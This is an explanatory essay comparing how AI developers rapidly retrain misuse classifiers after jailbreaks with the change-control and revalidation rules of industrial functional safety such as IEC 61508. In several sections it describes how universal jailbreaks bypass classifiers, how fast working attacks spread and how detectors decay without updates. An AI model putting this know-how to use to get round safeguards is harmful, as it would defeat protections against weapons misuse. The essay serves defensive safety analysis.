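# Continuous patching of AI misuse classifiers and the modification rules of functional safety

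## Misuse classifiers, functional safety and what counts as a change

A misuse classifier is an AI model, usually a small one, that a developer places around a larger AI model to stop people from using the larger one to cause serious harm. The larger model, the kind behind a chatbot, will discuss almost anything, while the classifier has one narrow task. It scores each request or answer on, for example, how much it would help someone build a biological weapon, and blocks the exchange when the score passes a set level. Functional safety is a much older field that deals with the control and protection systems that shut down a chemical plant, stop a train or brake a car when something goes wrong.

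Engineers in both fields have to alter protective systems that people already rely on, but they do so in nearly opposite ways. AI developers aim to retrain a classifier within days of learning that someone has bypassed it. Under functional safety standards, engineers first work out what a change could affect, then retest the altered system before they trust it again.

### Where a classifier sits and how it fails

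Developers train the large model itself to refuse dangerous requests. The classifier is a separate barrier, so a person who talks the model out of refusing still has to get past the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system that uses two. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer piece by piece while the model produces it. The two overlap on purpose, so that the input classifier can catch requests written to slip an answer past the output classifier.

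An output classifier that scores an answer without the question can miss harmful content, because an answer can look harmless alone and mean something quite different beside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, therefore replaces the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request. Paid red-teamers (people who attack a system with its owner's consent) tried both designs. They found 13 serious breaches of the older pair in about 695,000 queries, and two breaches of the exchange classifier in about 226,000. The exchange classifier's breach rate was roughly half that of the pair, but two breaches are too few for a reliable ratio, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

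Any classifier can make two kinds of error: blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or letting a dangerous one through (a false negative). Lowering the threshold, the score at which blocking starts, catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones, such as chemistry students' questions. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's account of its first deployment of these classifiers with a new model, treats false positives as unavoidable, but their number makes a large practical difference. The 2025 research system refused 0.38% of ordinary customer traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for their best design, which they ran on live traffic without letting it block anything. Hardly any ordinary traffic can concern weapons, so these figures roughly measure the false positive rate.

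False negatives matter most when someone can produce them at will. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works for most of the harmful requests in a domain, while an ordinary one may work for only a single question. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because its biosecurity advisers reported that the serious help an AI model could give a would-be weapon maker comes over a long period and many exchanges. A method that works on question after question would therefore help such a person much more than one leaked fact, such as a chemical formula that any library holds.

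Even universal jailbreaks differ in how useful they are to an attacker, because many make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. These losses do little to reassure the researchers, because the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests to them that attackers can probably find others that degrade the model less.

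No developer claims a perfect classifier. Anthropic reports that paid outside testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks before launch, and that it found remedies for them. For jailbreaks found later, it planned rapid response, which means retraining or adjusting a safeguard soon after a jailbreak is found, often from a few examples. It said it aimed to reinforce the classifiers within "days to weeks", depending on the severity of the threat.

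### A pressure tank

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international standards for electrical technology, defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. In an example from IEC (2004), a heat sensor that cuts the power before an electric motor overheats provides functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same danger, but it is not functional safety because it is passive.

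*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives a fuller example. A tank separates gas from liquid, and the hazard (the potential source of harm) is explosive gas under pressure. About once a year, the valve on the outlet shuts when it should not and the pressure climbs. Without other protection, the tank could burst. The tolerable frequency for a burst is once in a thousand years, so the plant's engineers need protection that cuts the frequency by a factor of 1,000.

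They divide the work between two devices. An automatic shutdown, made up of a pressure sensor, a safety computer and a valve that closes the inlet, may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed. A purely mechanical relief valve may fail at most once in ten. If the failures are independent, the devices fail together at most once in every 1,000 times they are needed, which meets the target if they are needed once a year.

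The automatic shutdown is a safety function, which is a specified action that brings or keeps a hazard under control. Engineers specify these actions precisely. In an example from IEC (2022), a valve on a pressure vessel must open in two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and the function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150.

Before the plant starts up, engineers check the shutdown function in two ways. Verification is checking that each development step met its specification, for instance that the program in the safety computer matches its design document. Validation is checking that the finished system meets its safety requirements, for instance that the inlet valve closes in time when pressure rises in the real tank. The system then runs for 10 to 30 years, sometimes longer. Staff test the valves, log failures and recalculate reliability, and independent reviewers return perhaps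 every five years. The shutdown function stays the same unless someone formally proposes a change.

The general standard for such systems is IEC 61508. It was first published in 1998, the current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* puts the next one in early 2027. Sector standards adapt it to particular industries, including IEC 61511 for process plants like the one with the tank, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 61513 for nuclear power.

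### Modification, impact analysis and regression

Lundteigen recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety engineers distrusted them, partly because software is much easier to alter than hard-wired relays, and an alteration could introduce a fault that nobody noticed until the safety function was needed.

*Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* (Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues) compares definitions across several standards and finds that IEC 61508 defines neither "change" nor "modification". ISO 26262 defines a modification as an authorised alteration, but uses the word only for making a new item out of an existing one. The broad sense, any change to a safety-related system after its validation, is the useful one for comparison with AI. Lundteigen's list of modifications includes firmware upgrades, replacement sensors, revised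 maintenance procedures and longer intervals between tests. Even a new setpoint, the pressure at which the shutdown triggers, may mean the team has to revisit the original hazard analysis.

Impact analysis identifies which parts of a system, and which safety claims, a proposed change affects. For software, *So what's an impact analysis*, from the safety equipment certifier exida, explains that the analysis must establish which program modules the change touches and which earlier steps the team must repeat.

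Engineers most fear that a modification will cause a regression, in which the new version gets wrong something an earlier version did correctly. For example, a technician might reprogram the tank's shutdown to accept a second sensor and, in doing so, disable its response to the first. For a misuse classifier, a regression could be an old jailbreak that works again after an update, or a routine question about vaccines that the previous version allowed and the new one blocks.

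Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) examined 34 incidents involving control systems. According to IEC's summary of the study, changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of them, or about seven incidents. The sample is small, and HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reprints an analysis from 1995, although HSE considers the findings still valid. The figures also don't show how often changes cause incidents, because nobody counted the changes that went well. Around 65% of the incidents resulted from faults in specification, design or installation, which were present before the system entered service and would remain if it were never modified.

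### The changes a classifier undergoes

Classifiers change far more often than pressure shutdowns, and in at least five ways. In rapid response, the most frequent change is new training data. The developer adds examples of a newly discovered jailbreak and retrains the classifier, leaving its design and policy as they were. Even this small edit is hard to confine. In a safety computer, a programmer can point to the lines that changed, but retraining shifts the numerical weights throughout a classifier, so its verdict on a request unrelated to the jailbreak may change too.

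A developer can also rewrite the policy. Sharma and colleagues train their classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written account of harmful and permissible content. Changing that text changes what the classifier is for. Anthropic's first deployed version covered only biological weapons, and the company was already considering whether to extend it to some chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. In the tank example, that resembles adding a new hazard to the analysis.

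Moving the threshold is the simplest change because it alters only one number, and it is the change most like a new setpoint. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

A new architecture rearranges the parts of the safeguard, as when an exchange classifier replaced the pair of input and output classifiers. The same team then built a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a stronger one. It later added probes, which are very small classifiers that work from the guarded model's internal signals. Probes save a great deal of compute, but because they depend on the guarded model's signals, a developer who replaces that model has to train new probes.

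Finally, the developer can build the classifier on a new underlying model. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned their exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 and the second stage of the later cascade from Claude Haiku 4.5. A new underlying model can replace the whole classifier without changing what it is required to do. The developer can also keep the classifier and upgrade the large model behind it. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little for robustness, because in the earlier tests the robustness of the whole system depended mainly on the classifier. A safety engineer would probably still log the upgrade as a change to the plant.

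These changes can either tighten a classifier, so that it blocks more, or loosen it, so that it blocks less. Patching a jailbreak tightens it. Anthropic also plans for loosening by allowing exemptions from certain classifier actions for organisations that pass its vetting, though it keeps the right to switch the blocking back on. A mistake in tightening mostly inconveniences legitimate users, while a mistake in loosening can let through someone making a weapon.

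The distinction is clear for a threshold. If the scores stay the same, a lower threshold blocks everything the old one did and more, just as a lower trip pressure does in the tank. But a retrained classifier may let through something the old version stopped, even if the developer meant only to tighten it. The developer therefore has to test whether an update tightened the classifier.

### Change or delay as the source of danger

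Suppose that a misuse classifier can count as a safety function, where the hazard is a person who would use the model to cause serious harm and the specified action is to block the model's help. Not everyone would accept this, since the IEC's 2004 guide leaves precautions against unauthorised persons outside the standard. The IEC's draft scope for the third edition also confines its binding rules on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis, and Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting artificial intelligence at all.

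The remaining disagreement is about where the danger comes from. The functional safety standards treat change as the source, because modifying a validated shutdown system invalidates some of the evidence for it. The hazard is gas in a tank, so no adversary is looking for a weak point while the engineers analyse the change. If the old system has a known fault, the plant can add other protection or stop production until the analysis is finished.

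AI developers treat delay as the source of danger. A classifier that passes every test can fail a day later without being changed, because someone has found a jailbreak and perhaps posted it. The important measure is then exposure time, the time during which someone knows a working jailbreak that has not yet been blocked. Every day a developer spends on analysis adds a day of exposure.

The two approaches differ less than this suggests. Myklebust and colleagues remind safety engineers that doing nothing also carries risks, and Anthropic lists testing of updated classifiers before deployment among its measures. The practical question is how much checking a patch needs, and who has to do it, while a jailbreak is in use. A developer could patch first and check afterwards, or revalidate every version before release. It could also agree a predetermined change plan, which is approved in advance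 and describes which changes the developer may make and which tests each must pass. Or it could base its safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, on the quality of its response process rather than on each version of the classifier.

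## The case for patching within days

Test results for a misuse classifier go out of date even if nobody changes it, because people study how to get around it and tell each other what they find. A pressure shutdown left as its engineers validated it keeps most of its evidence, since regular tests catch stuck valves and drifting sensors. Patching first and checking afterwards may look careless to a safety engineer, but a developer who holds back a classifier patch to preserve its test results is protecting evidence that gets weaker every day.

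The tank's shutdown helps to explain this. Engineers can rely on its failure figure, at most once in every 100 times the plant needs it, because its failures are unrelated to the events that make it necessary. A classifier might also miss one dangerous request in 100 during testing. But once someone finds a universal jailbreak, the classifier largely stops protecting against that person and anyone they tell, even though the tested average hasn't changed. On this view, a lightly tested patch should be compared with a classifier that its owner already knows to be failing.

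### Decay in an unchanged detector

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a jailbreak detector gets worse without updates. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, all dated between February and December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month only. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at first to 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained a copy every week on the newly arrived prompts. With both versions set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000 by mistake, the retrained copy caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the period and the unchanged detector caught 95.8%. Nobody had to label the new prompts by hand, because each week's detector labelled the training data for the next.

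The researchers assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and the data include no attacks aimed at it. Most of the jailbreaks came from an archived website, and the researchers favoured those with many votes or rising votes. The detector's decay therefore came from jailbreaks going in and out of fashion, and from people replacing methods that chatbot makers had blocked. Attackers who probe the detector directly should degrade it faster, though the data don't show how much faster. The results also support updating more clearly than they support updating quickly, because in the final month a detector retrained monthly did just as well as one retrained weekly.

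The case for patching within days rests more on how fast a working attack spreads. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game where players defended virtual bank accounts guarded by a language model and tried to break into other people's accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account. When an attack succeeded, the victim used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached that player. Of the reuse in the two weeks after a successful attack, 81% came within the first day.

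The same records also suggest that repair helps. After a player changed a broken defence, the success rate of attacks closely related to the one that broke it fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to their success rate against other defenders. However, the records come from a game played in 2023 and 2024, with older models and rewards for attacking. The players were trying to make a model ignore its owner's instructions, not to get weapons advice from it, and someone who wants to build a weapon has more reason to keep quiet than a player in a game.

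Developers would not need to patch classifiers within days if they could build one that nobody could bypass. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) doubted that anyone would do so soon. They pointed out that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release, and that a decade of work on making image recognition resist attack had brought little progress. Instead, they proposed rapid response, in which developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them, and block the whole type after seeing a handful of cases.

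### From a report to a new classifier

A developer has to learn that a jailbreak exists before it can patch it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets, and runs slower, stronger classifiers over traffic to look for what the live ones missed. Its response then depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much useful help it yields, what each fix would cost and how much the fix would hinder legitimate users.

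A few reported prompts are usually not enough to train on, so the developer has a language model write many more in the same style for different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation and generated 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak. The aim is for the classifier to recognize the type even when the wording or topic changes.

The developer next adds harmless requests, because a classifier trained only on attacks can reduce its misses by blocking more of everything. Peng and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, retrained the classifier on the mixture, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before. This makes it harder to mistake a general increase in blocking for better recognition of jailbreaks. The developer then tests the retrained classifier on attacks and ordinary questions and,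 if the results are acceptable, rolls it out to users.

Anthropic reported that creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, so the computing for a candidate could be finished in under three hours. Putting it into production sometimes took days more. Anthropic's plan allows for these delays. According to the plan, existing classifiers can often be adjusted in one to ten days, but a jailbreak that exposes a more basic weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

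Attackers work more slowly than defenders, at least at first. In a public challenge against earlier classifiers, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. An advocate of patching can compare those 50 hours with the three that a new classifier takes. This somewhat overstates the defender's advantage, because an attacker whose method stops working may only need to alter it, and because the classifiers in the challenge were larger than the ones Anthropic deploys.

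### One example of each attack

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark around six published types of jailbreak to test how much a defence can learn from a few successful attacks. For each type, they prepared attacks on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. They gave the defence a few successful attacks from the first set. The second set tested it on the same type of jailbreak, and the third on an unseen, altered version, to represent an attacker who adapts an old method. They ran the attacks on three language models, each behind a filter that screened incoming prompts, and used another model to judge whether the answers were harmful.

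They compared five ways of using the examples:

| Method | How it uses the observed and generated jailbreaks | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the guard | Retrains the filter model on them | Largest cut in attack success on seen and altered types, smallest rise in refusals |
| Regular expressions | Has a language model write text-matching rules | Strong after one example, but much weaker on altered types |
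| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical representations of prompts | Also lost much of its effect on altered types |
| Few-shot guard | Shows the filter the five most similar known attacks with each new prompt | Held up better on altered types than the rules or the embedding classifier |
| Defence prompt | Adds protective text to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on altered types, but gained little from extra generated examples |

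Fine-tuning after a single example of each attack type cut the success rate of attacks more than 240-fold on the types already seen and more than 15-fold on altered versions. Much of this reduction came from the generated variants. The average success rate across both kinds of test was about 12% after fine-tuning without them and about 1.3% with the full 1,000 variants per type. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

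A 1.3% success rate is low for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, a person who made 100 of them would have a 73% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and one success is far from the sustained help that Anthropic's advisers worry about. The calculation mainly shows that a persistent attacker can still succeed after a large proportional cut in the success rate.

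The benchmark's altered attacks are also an imperfect stand-in for real opponents, because the researchers chose them in advance and nobody designed new ones to get round the patched filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that people who know how a rapid response system works may be able to exploit its particular behaviour. The benchmark therefore measures how well a patch blocks variants of an attack on the day the patch goes live. The harmful requests came from a public, general-purpose collection, so the results don't establish how the method performs on the specialised biology questions that a weapons classifier has to judge.

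### Testing on later attacks

In May 2025, Anthropic tested how well a classifier trained on variants of earlier attacks blocks later ones. It took about 16,000 prompts from the paid red-teaming that Sharma and colleagues had described and split them by time stamp into an earlier and a later half. Anthropic generated variants of the earlier half, trained a classifier on them, and ran it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

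The date split makes this result more useful than a random split would. Red-teamers often send many near-identical prompts, and a random split would put close copies in both the training and test halves. Splitting by date tests whether training on earlier attacks prepares a classifier for later ones, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to ship a patch.

Some overlap probably remains, because a person attacking on the last day of the first half may have carried on with the same ideas the next morning. The later red-teamers were also attacking the system as it stood at the time, so they could not react to the patched classifier. Anthropic's test therefore measures how much of the next wave a patch would stop if the attackers didn't notice it. The test also drew on half of the prompts, around 8,000, whereas a developer answering a fresh report may have only one or a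 few examples. Peng and colleagues tested with a handful of examples, but they did not test the passage of time.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocked more harmless biology questions, and expects adding more harmless examples to help. It also says that some future jailbreaks will probably defeat this whole approach and require a different kind of protection.

### Patching as a routine

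By 2026 some companies had moved from experiments to regular production updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a guardrail, a similar kind of classifier, to businesses that use language models. The team deployed the first version at the end of March 2026 and updated it from live traffic over the following months.

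Two kinds of failure trigger an update. One is a new jailbreak technique, which staff learn of from customers' reports, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. They write a description of it and supply at least 30 examples. The other is a harmful topic that the guardrail was not trained on, such as requests for help with gambling. These requests look ordinary, so a detector that searches for strange wording misses them. The system instead measures how far each conversation is in meaning from the training data, groups the distant ones, and sends any group of 30 or more to staff. A person must confirm either kind of failure before the update starts.

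Three software agents, programs that use language models to carry out a task, then do most of the work:

- The first writes about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new topic, the harmless half stays on the same subject, so the guardrail can't pass simply by recognising the topic and has to tell a request for gambling tips from a question about avoiding gambling.
- The second checks the labels and runs the current guardrail on each example eight times. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones.
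- The third trains a fresh model on all the data from this and earlier rounds and decides what happens to it.

The second agent's selection matters because an old guardrail tends to make mostly one kind of error on a new threat, either missing harmful requests or blocking harmless ones. The version from March caught only 42.58% of harmful gambling requests. On one new jailbreak technique, it caught nearly all the attacks but also blocked 66.87% of harmless requests in the same style. After their updates, the guardrails caught about 98% of the harmful requests in both cases and blocked under 2% of the harmless ones.

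The third agent decides whether to deploy a new version by a fixed rule based on F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guardrail misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. The new version goes live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system starts again with new data. In between, the system runs a second round of training aimed at the remaining errors, and after two failures it hands the problem to staff. A safety engineer would find the repeated tests on old threats familiar, but probably not accepting a five-point loss on one of them.

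An update took about 16 hours, or 24 with the second round of training, and needed about two hours of staff time. Sangfor's manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text, in which the models that write the examples are weak. Ming and colleagues say the pace now depends on how quickly threats surface and updates pass release review, which agrees with Anthropic's experience that deployment can take longer than training.

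These are a vendor's figures for its own product. "Closed" means that the new version passed the company's threshold, and the main tests came from its own customers' traffic. The guardrail also scored between 92 and 97 on three sets of published attacks that the team had reproduced and kept out of training. None of these results shows how long a fix lasted once attackers met it. The system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, whereas the weapons scenario that concerns Anthropic involves dozens. The new topics in the published trial were misinformation and gambling, not weapons.

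*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts to new jailbreaks without retraining. It keeps three databases, which hold known jailbreak prompts, summaries of published attack methods, and typical answers from jailbroken models. One agent compares each incoming request with the first two, and another compares the model's answer with the third. When the second agent flags a request that the first let through, the system adds the prompt to its database. It can also search the web for new prompts and papers every week or month. When the system started with empty databases and learned only from its own misses, its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack requests.

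This design has an advantage for the argument about change that Chang and colleagues do not discuss. Retraining shifts a classifier's behaviour on all inputs at once, whereas an engineer can read, date and delete a new database entry. The entry's effect should also stay closer to prompts that resemble it, although nobody has measured that here. The system is slow, with the first agent taking an average of 6.8 seconds per request and the second adding 3.6. It also learned least from attacks whose wording varies a lot. In a test on jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, a version with a full database missed 13.7% at the request stage, and the second agent caught only 15.9% of those. The feedback loop would therefore learn from about one in six of its misses. Chang and colleagues also chose three older models with relatively weak built-in protection, so that the guardrail's effect would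 be easier to see.

Both systems respond only after an attack. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a guardrail that trains continuously against an automated attacker that keeps changing its methods. The guardrail flagged an average of 95.0% of harmful material across nine benchmarks, more than any other guardrail in the comparison. That average does not include harmless requests blocked by mistake, and fixed benchmarks are an odd way to test a defence meant to keep up with changing attacks.

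### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

All the timings above start when someone at the company learns of the threat. Sangfor's 16 hours include the two that staff spend confirming it, but not the time it passed through unnoticed. The exposure time that matters for safety also includes that undetected period.

Piet and colleagues tested the weekly retrained detector on two automated attack programs that were absent from their data. Of the prompts that had produced harmful answers, it caught 10% from one program and 14% from the other. A separate monitor, which judged prompts by their effect on a model and ignored their wording, caught 51% and 79%. That monitor made more mistakes on familiar jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to flag new ones for an analyst. Frequent retraining copes with gradual change but has to be combined with another way of discovering sudden changes.

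Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a would-be weapon maker will find a good private jailbreak well before bounty hunters and other researchers do, or buy one that its sellers have kept from everyone else. This is a judgement about people's behaviour, and there is little public evidence for or against it. But on the problem of detection, advocates of fast patching can fairly reply that a jailbreak takes just as long to discover whether the developer then patches it in a day or spends a month on analysis, and that the month adds to the time it can be used.

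Patching within days also assumes that the harm takes longer than that. Peng and colleagues say rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage, and that a developer should not rely on it alone where one answer could cause a disaster. The threat Anthropic describes, in which a weapon maker needs guidance for weeks or months, meets this condition, because a jailbreak that works for three days would give such a person only part of the help. Anthropic admits some uncertainty, since someone might quickly get a usable plan and carry it out without further help from the model. It accepts that its protection is weaker against this threat. A faster patch would do little about it, because the attacker would already have the plan.

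## The case for analysing and revalidating every change

Patching after a failure can work when harm builds up slowly, but a single pressure vessel burst can kill people nearby. Engineers who protect plants with such vessels worry about repairs as well as faults, because a hurried repair can remove protection that the plant still had.

### Accidents that began with a change

In 1974 a chemical factory at Flixborough, England, installed a temporary pipe. According to Human Factors 101's *Technical change*, the pipe failed after two months and released hot cyclohexane, which mixed with the air and exploded, killing 28 people and destroying the plant. The official inquiry considered the plant well designed and built, and blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity". Many companies then wrote procedures for controlling technical changes.

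The same page retells a case from Trevor Kletz's book *What Went Wrong?* that is closer to a misuse classifier, because people altered a safeguard. A building's heating had to go off over a weekend for repairs, and someone worried that the water in the sprinklers would freeze. Staff replaced it with ethanol, which stays liquid in the cold but burns. Then a fire broke out. The ethanol would have passed a test for freezing, but an impact analysis would also have covered how the change affected the sprinklers' ability to put out fires.

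Kletz also considered when people make such mistakes. O'Reilly's *Modifications*, an extract from the book's chapter on the subject, describes plant start-up as a time when many modifications may be necessary and the pressure is always intense. A developer is under similar pressure when a jailbreak is circulating publicly.

Software needs the same care because a change that seems small and local may affect the whole system, according to Elsmar's *Software Validation After a Change*, a guidance text on a quality-management forum. After any change, the developer therefore has to revalidate the whole program and rerun tests on unaltered parts that the change could have affected. Myklebust and colleagues want people with different expertise to take part in an impact analysis, partly because software can alter a device's electromagnetic compatibility (how well it works alongside other electrical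 equipment without interference), an effect few programmers would look for.

HSE's study of 34 control system incidents helps to put these cases in proportion. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a trade report on the study, gives the whole breakdown by primary cause:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
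| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Changes after commissioning are the second-largest group, ahead of errors by operators and maintenance staff. The largest group, specification errors, is relevant to modifications too. A patch has a specification, even if it is only "block this jailbreak", and a team that settles it in an hour can easily leave something out. With only 34 incidents, though, the ranking of the smaller groups could easily have been different.

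### The procedure in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 deals with modification at more than one level. Part 1 covers the whole installation, including the hazards of the equipment that the safety system protects, and Part 3 covers the software. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* is a guide for assessors, the people who judge whether software meets Part 3. It lists the evidence they should look for, most of it at every safety integrity level, or SIL, a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function has to be. For a change to software already in use, the steps are roughly these:

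1. Someone files a request that states which hazards the change may affect, how far it extends and why it is necessary.
2. The team carries out an impact analysis, which must also list the documents that need updating.
3. Someone with the authority to do so approves the change. Nobody alters the operational software before then.
4. If the change affects functional safety, the team returns to the appropriate phase of development and works forward from there. A coding slip might take it back to the code, and a missing requirement back to the specification.
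5. The team verifies the changed modules again, then the modules that the change affects. It revalidates the complete system and tests it for regressions.
6. The team records the request, the analysis, the change and the test results, so that someone else can later trace each to the others.

The plan must name the people responsible, show that they are competent, and cover every installed copy of the software, which may be running at many sites. The guide also requires validation to show that the software does nothing unintended, and the sprinklers full of ethanol would have failed that requirement.

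Records also let a team undo a change. A companion checklist from The 61508 Association (2024) requires developers to be able to rebuild any earlier baseline (a fixed, identified version of the system). They therefore have to keep the requirements, code and test results under control, along with the tools that produced them. Carrone, who writes about the systems that protect particle accelerators, lists two failures that such records prevent. Someone may change the wrong version of a program, or staff may change a system and then be unable to return it to its previous state.

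Revalidation and testing must go as far as the SIL requires. The Association's two documents show how the demands rise:

| SIL | Rigour of methods | What tests of a module's structure must cover | Who may assess the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited acceptance criteria will do | Every entry point | An independent person |
| 2 | Limited acceptance criteria will do | Also every statement | An independent person or department, depending on the case |
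| 3 | Objective criteria, where available | Also every branch | An independent department or organisation, depending on the case |
| 4 | The highest available, such as formal proof | Also every condition | An independent organisation |

The tank's shutdown may fail at most once in 100 demands, which puts it at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The independence levels are strong recommendations, so a company may use a less independent assessor if it gives its reasons in writing.

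Nuclear regulators are stricter. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the requirements that eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries agree on. Teams must carry out any change to at least the standard of the original work, independent reviewers must examine it, and nobody may use the new software until its safety documents match it. For the most critical systems, the regulators do not distinguish major changes from minor ones, because a minor change implemented wrongly could still affect safety. Advice for the chemical industry is looser. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* varies the degree of control over changes to operating procedures according to whether the change is major or minor, though every plant modification still needs technical investigation and formal authorisation.

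ISO 26262, the car standard, has a similar change management procedure. Each change request needs an identifier, a reason and an exact description. The team analyses the proposed change's effect on safety, and authorised people then accept, reject or postpone the request. In the standard's terms, retraining a classifier would be a "change", not a "modification".

The procedure need not take months. Myklebust and colleagues adapt it to agile development, in which programmers work in rounds of one to four weeks. When the team selects an item for the next round, it checks whether the item affects safety. It also validates the system in increments, so less work remains for the final validation. The researchers know of companies whose inadequate impact analyses kept products off the market for months or years. They say the standards require the analysis without explaining how to do it, which leaves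 room for new methods but gives newcomers very little help.

### One new jailbreak, step by step

Suppose a bounty hunter reports a universal jailbreak against a classifier that guards against biological weapons, and the developer plans a rapid response. Several parts of the functional safety procedure for modifications fit this case well.

The report supplies most of the information the request needs. The hazard is serious help with a weapon, the reason for the change is a working bypass, and the scope is new training data for one classifier. Authorisation is also easy, because a named person can approve a retraining run in minutes. Sangfor's staff do much the same when they confirm a threat. A safety engineer would care more about who approved the fixed rule that Sangfor's system then follows to release a new guardrail.

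Returning to an earlier phase suits classifier patching better than one might expect. If the classifier failed because its training data contained nothing like the jailbreak, the developer goes back to the data. If the constitution has a gap, the developer goes back to the requirements. If more examples would not help, the developer has to reconsider the design, as Anthropic did when it moved to an exchange classifier. A rapid response team risks sending every jailbreak back to the data because that is the phase it can repeat in an afternoon.

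Through impact analysis, a developer can show that retraining a classifier leaves many other parts of the system unchanged, such as the large model, the logging system and any other classifier in the cascade. Inside the retrained classifier, however, nobody can identify an unaffected module, since training may shift every weight. Retraining only the last few layers would not solve this, because all requests still pass through them. Myklebust and colleagues say that impact analysis becomes extremely difficult and costly without traceability, the recorded links from each requirement to its code and tests. A classifier's developer can link a rule in the constitution to the tests for that rule, but not to the weights that implement it.

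In this situation the standard's logic leads to full revalidation, because a team that cannot show that a part is unaffected has to treat it as affected. Since the analysis would give the same answer every time, a developer could write it once and reuse it for every retraining on the same design, but would still need to run the tests each time. If anything, the engineers' reason for distrusting small changes applies more strongly to retraining a classifier than to changing ordinary software.

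Full revalidation could mean very different amounts of work. Anthropic's automated evaluation of a new classifier took one to two hours, and no developer has a good reason to skip that. But the original evidence for the classifiers included hundreds of thousands of queries from paid red-teamers, and repeating an exercise of that size would take far longer than training the patch. The standard offers little help in choosing an amount of testing between these two, because its measures of thoroughness don't suit neural networks. A test suite that covers every statement and branch of ordinary software has at least run all its logic. In a typical neural network, a handful of prompts runs nearly all the code, because the code mostly repeats the same arithmetic with different weights. A developer could therefore reach complete coverage and learn almost nothing about how accurately the classifier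 detects misuse.

Test results are also weak evidence about the cases between those tested. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns that for digital systems, testers can't extrapolate or interpolate to decide how many tests are enough. A mechanical relief valve that opens at 2.6 bar and at 3 bar will presumably open at 2.8, while software may behave differently at any value. With a classifier, rewording a request can change the verdict, and attackers will look for wordings that do. A fixed pass mark, such as blocking 95% of known jailbreaks, has the form of the objective criterion that the assessors' guide associates with higher rigour, but it gives much less confidence when attackers are trying to avoid the test cases.

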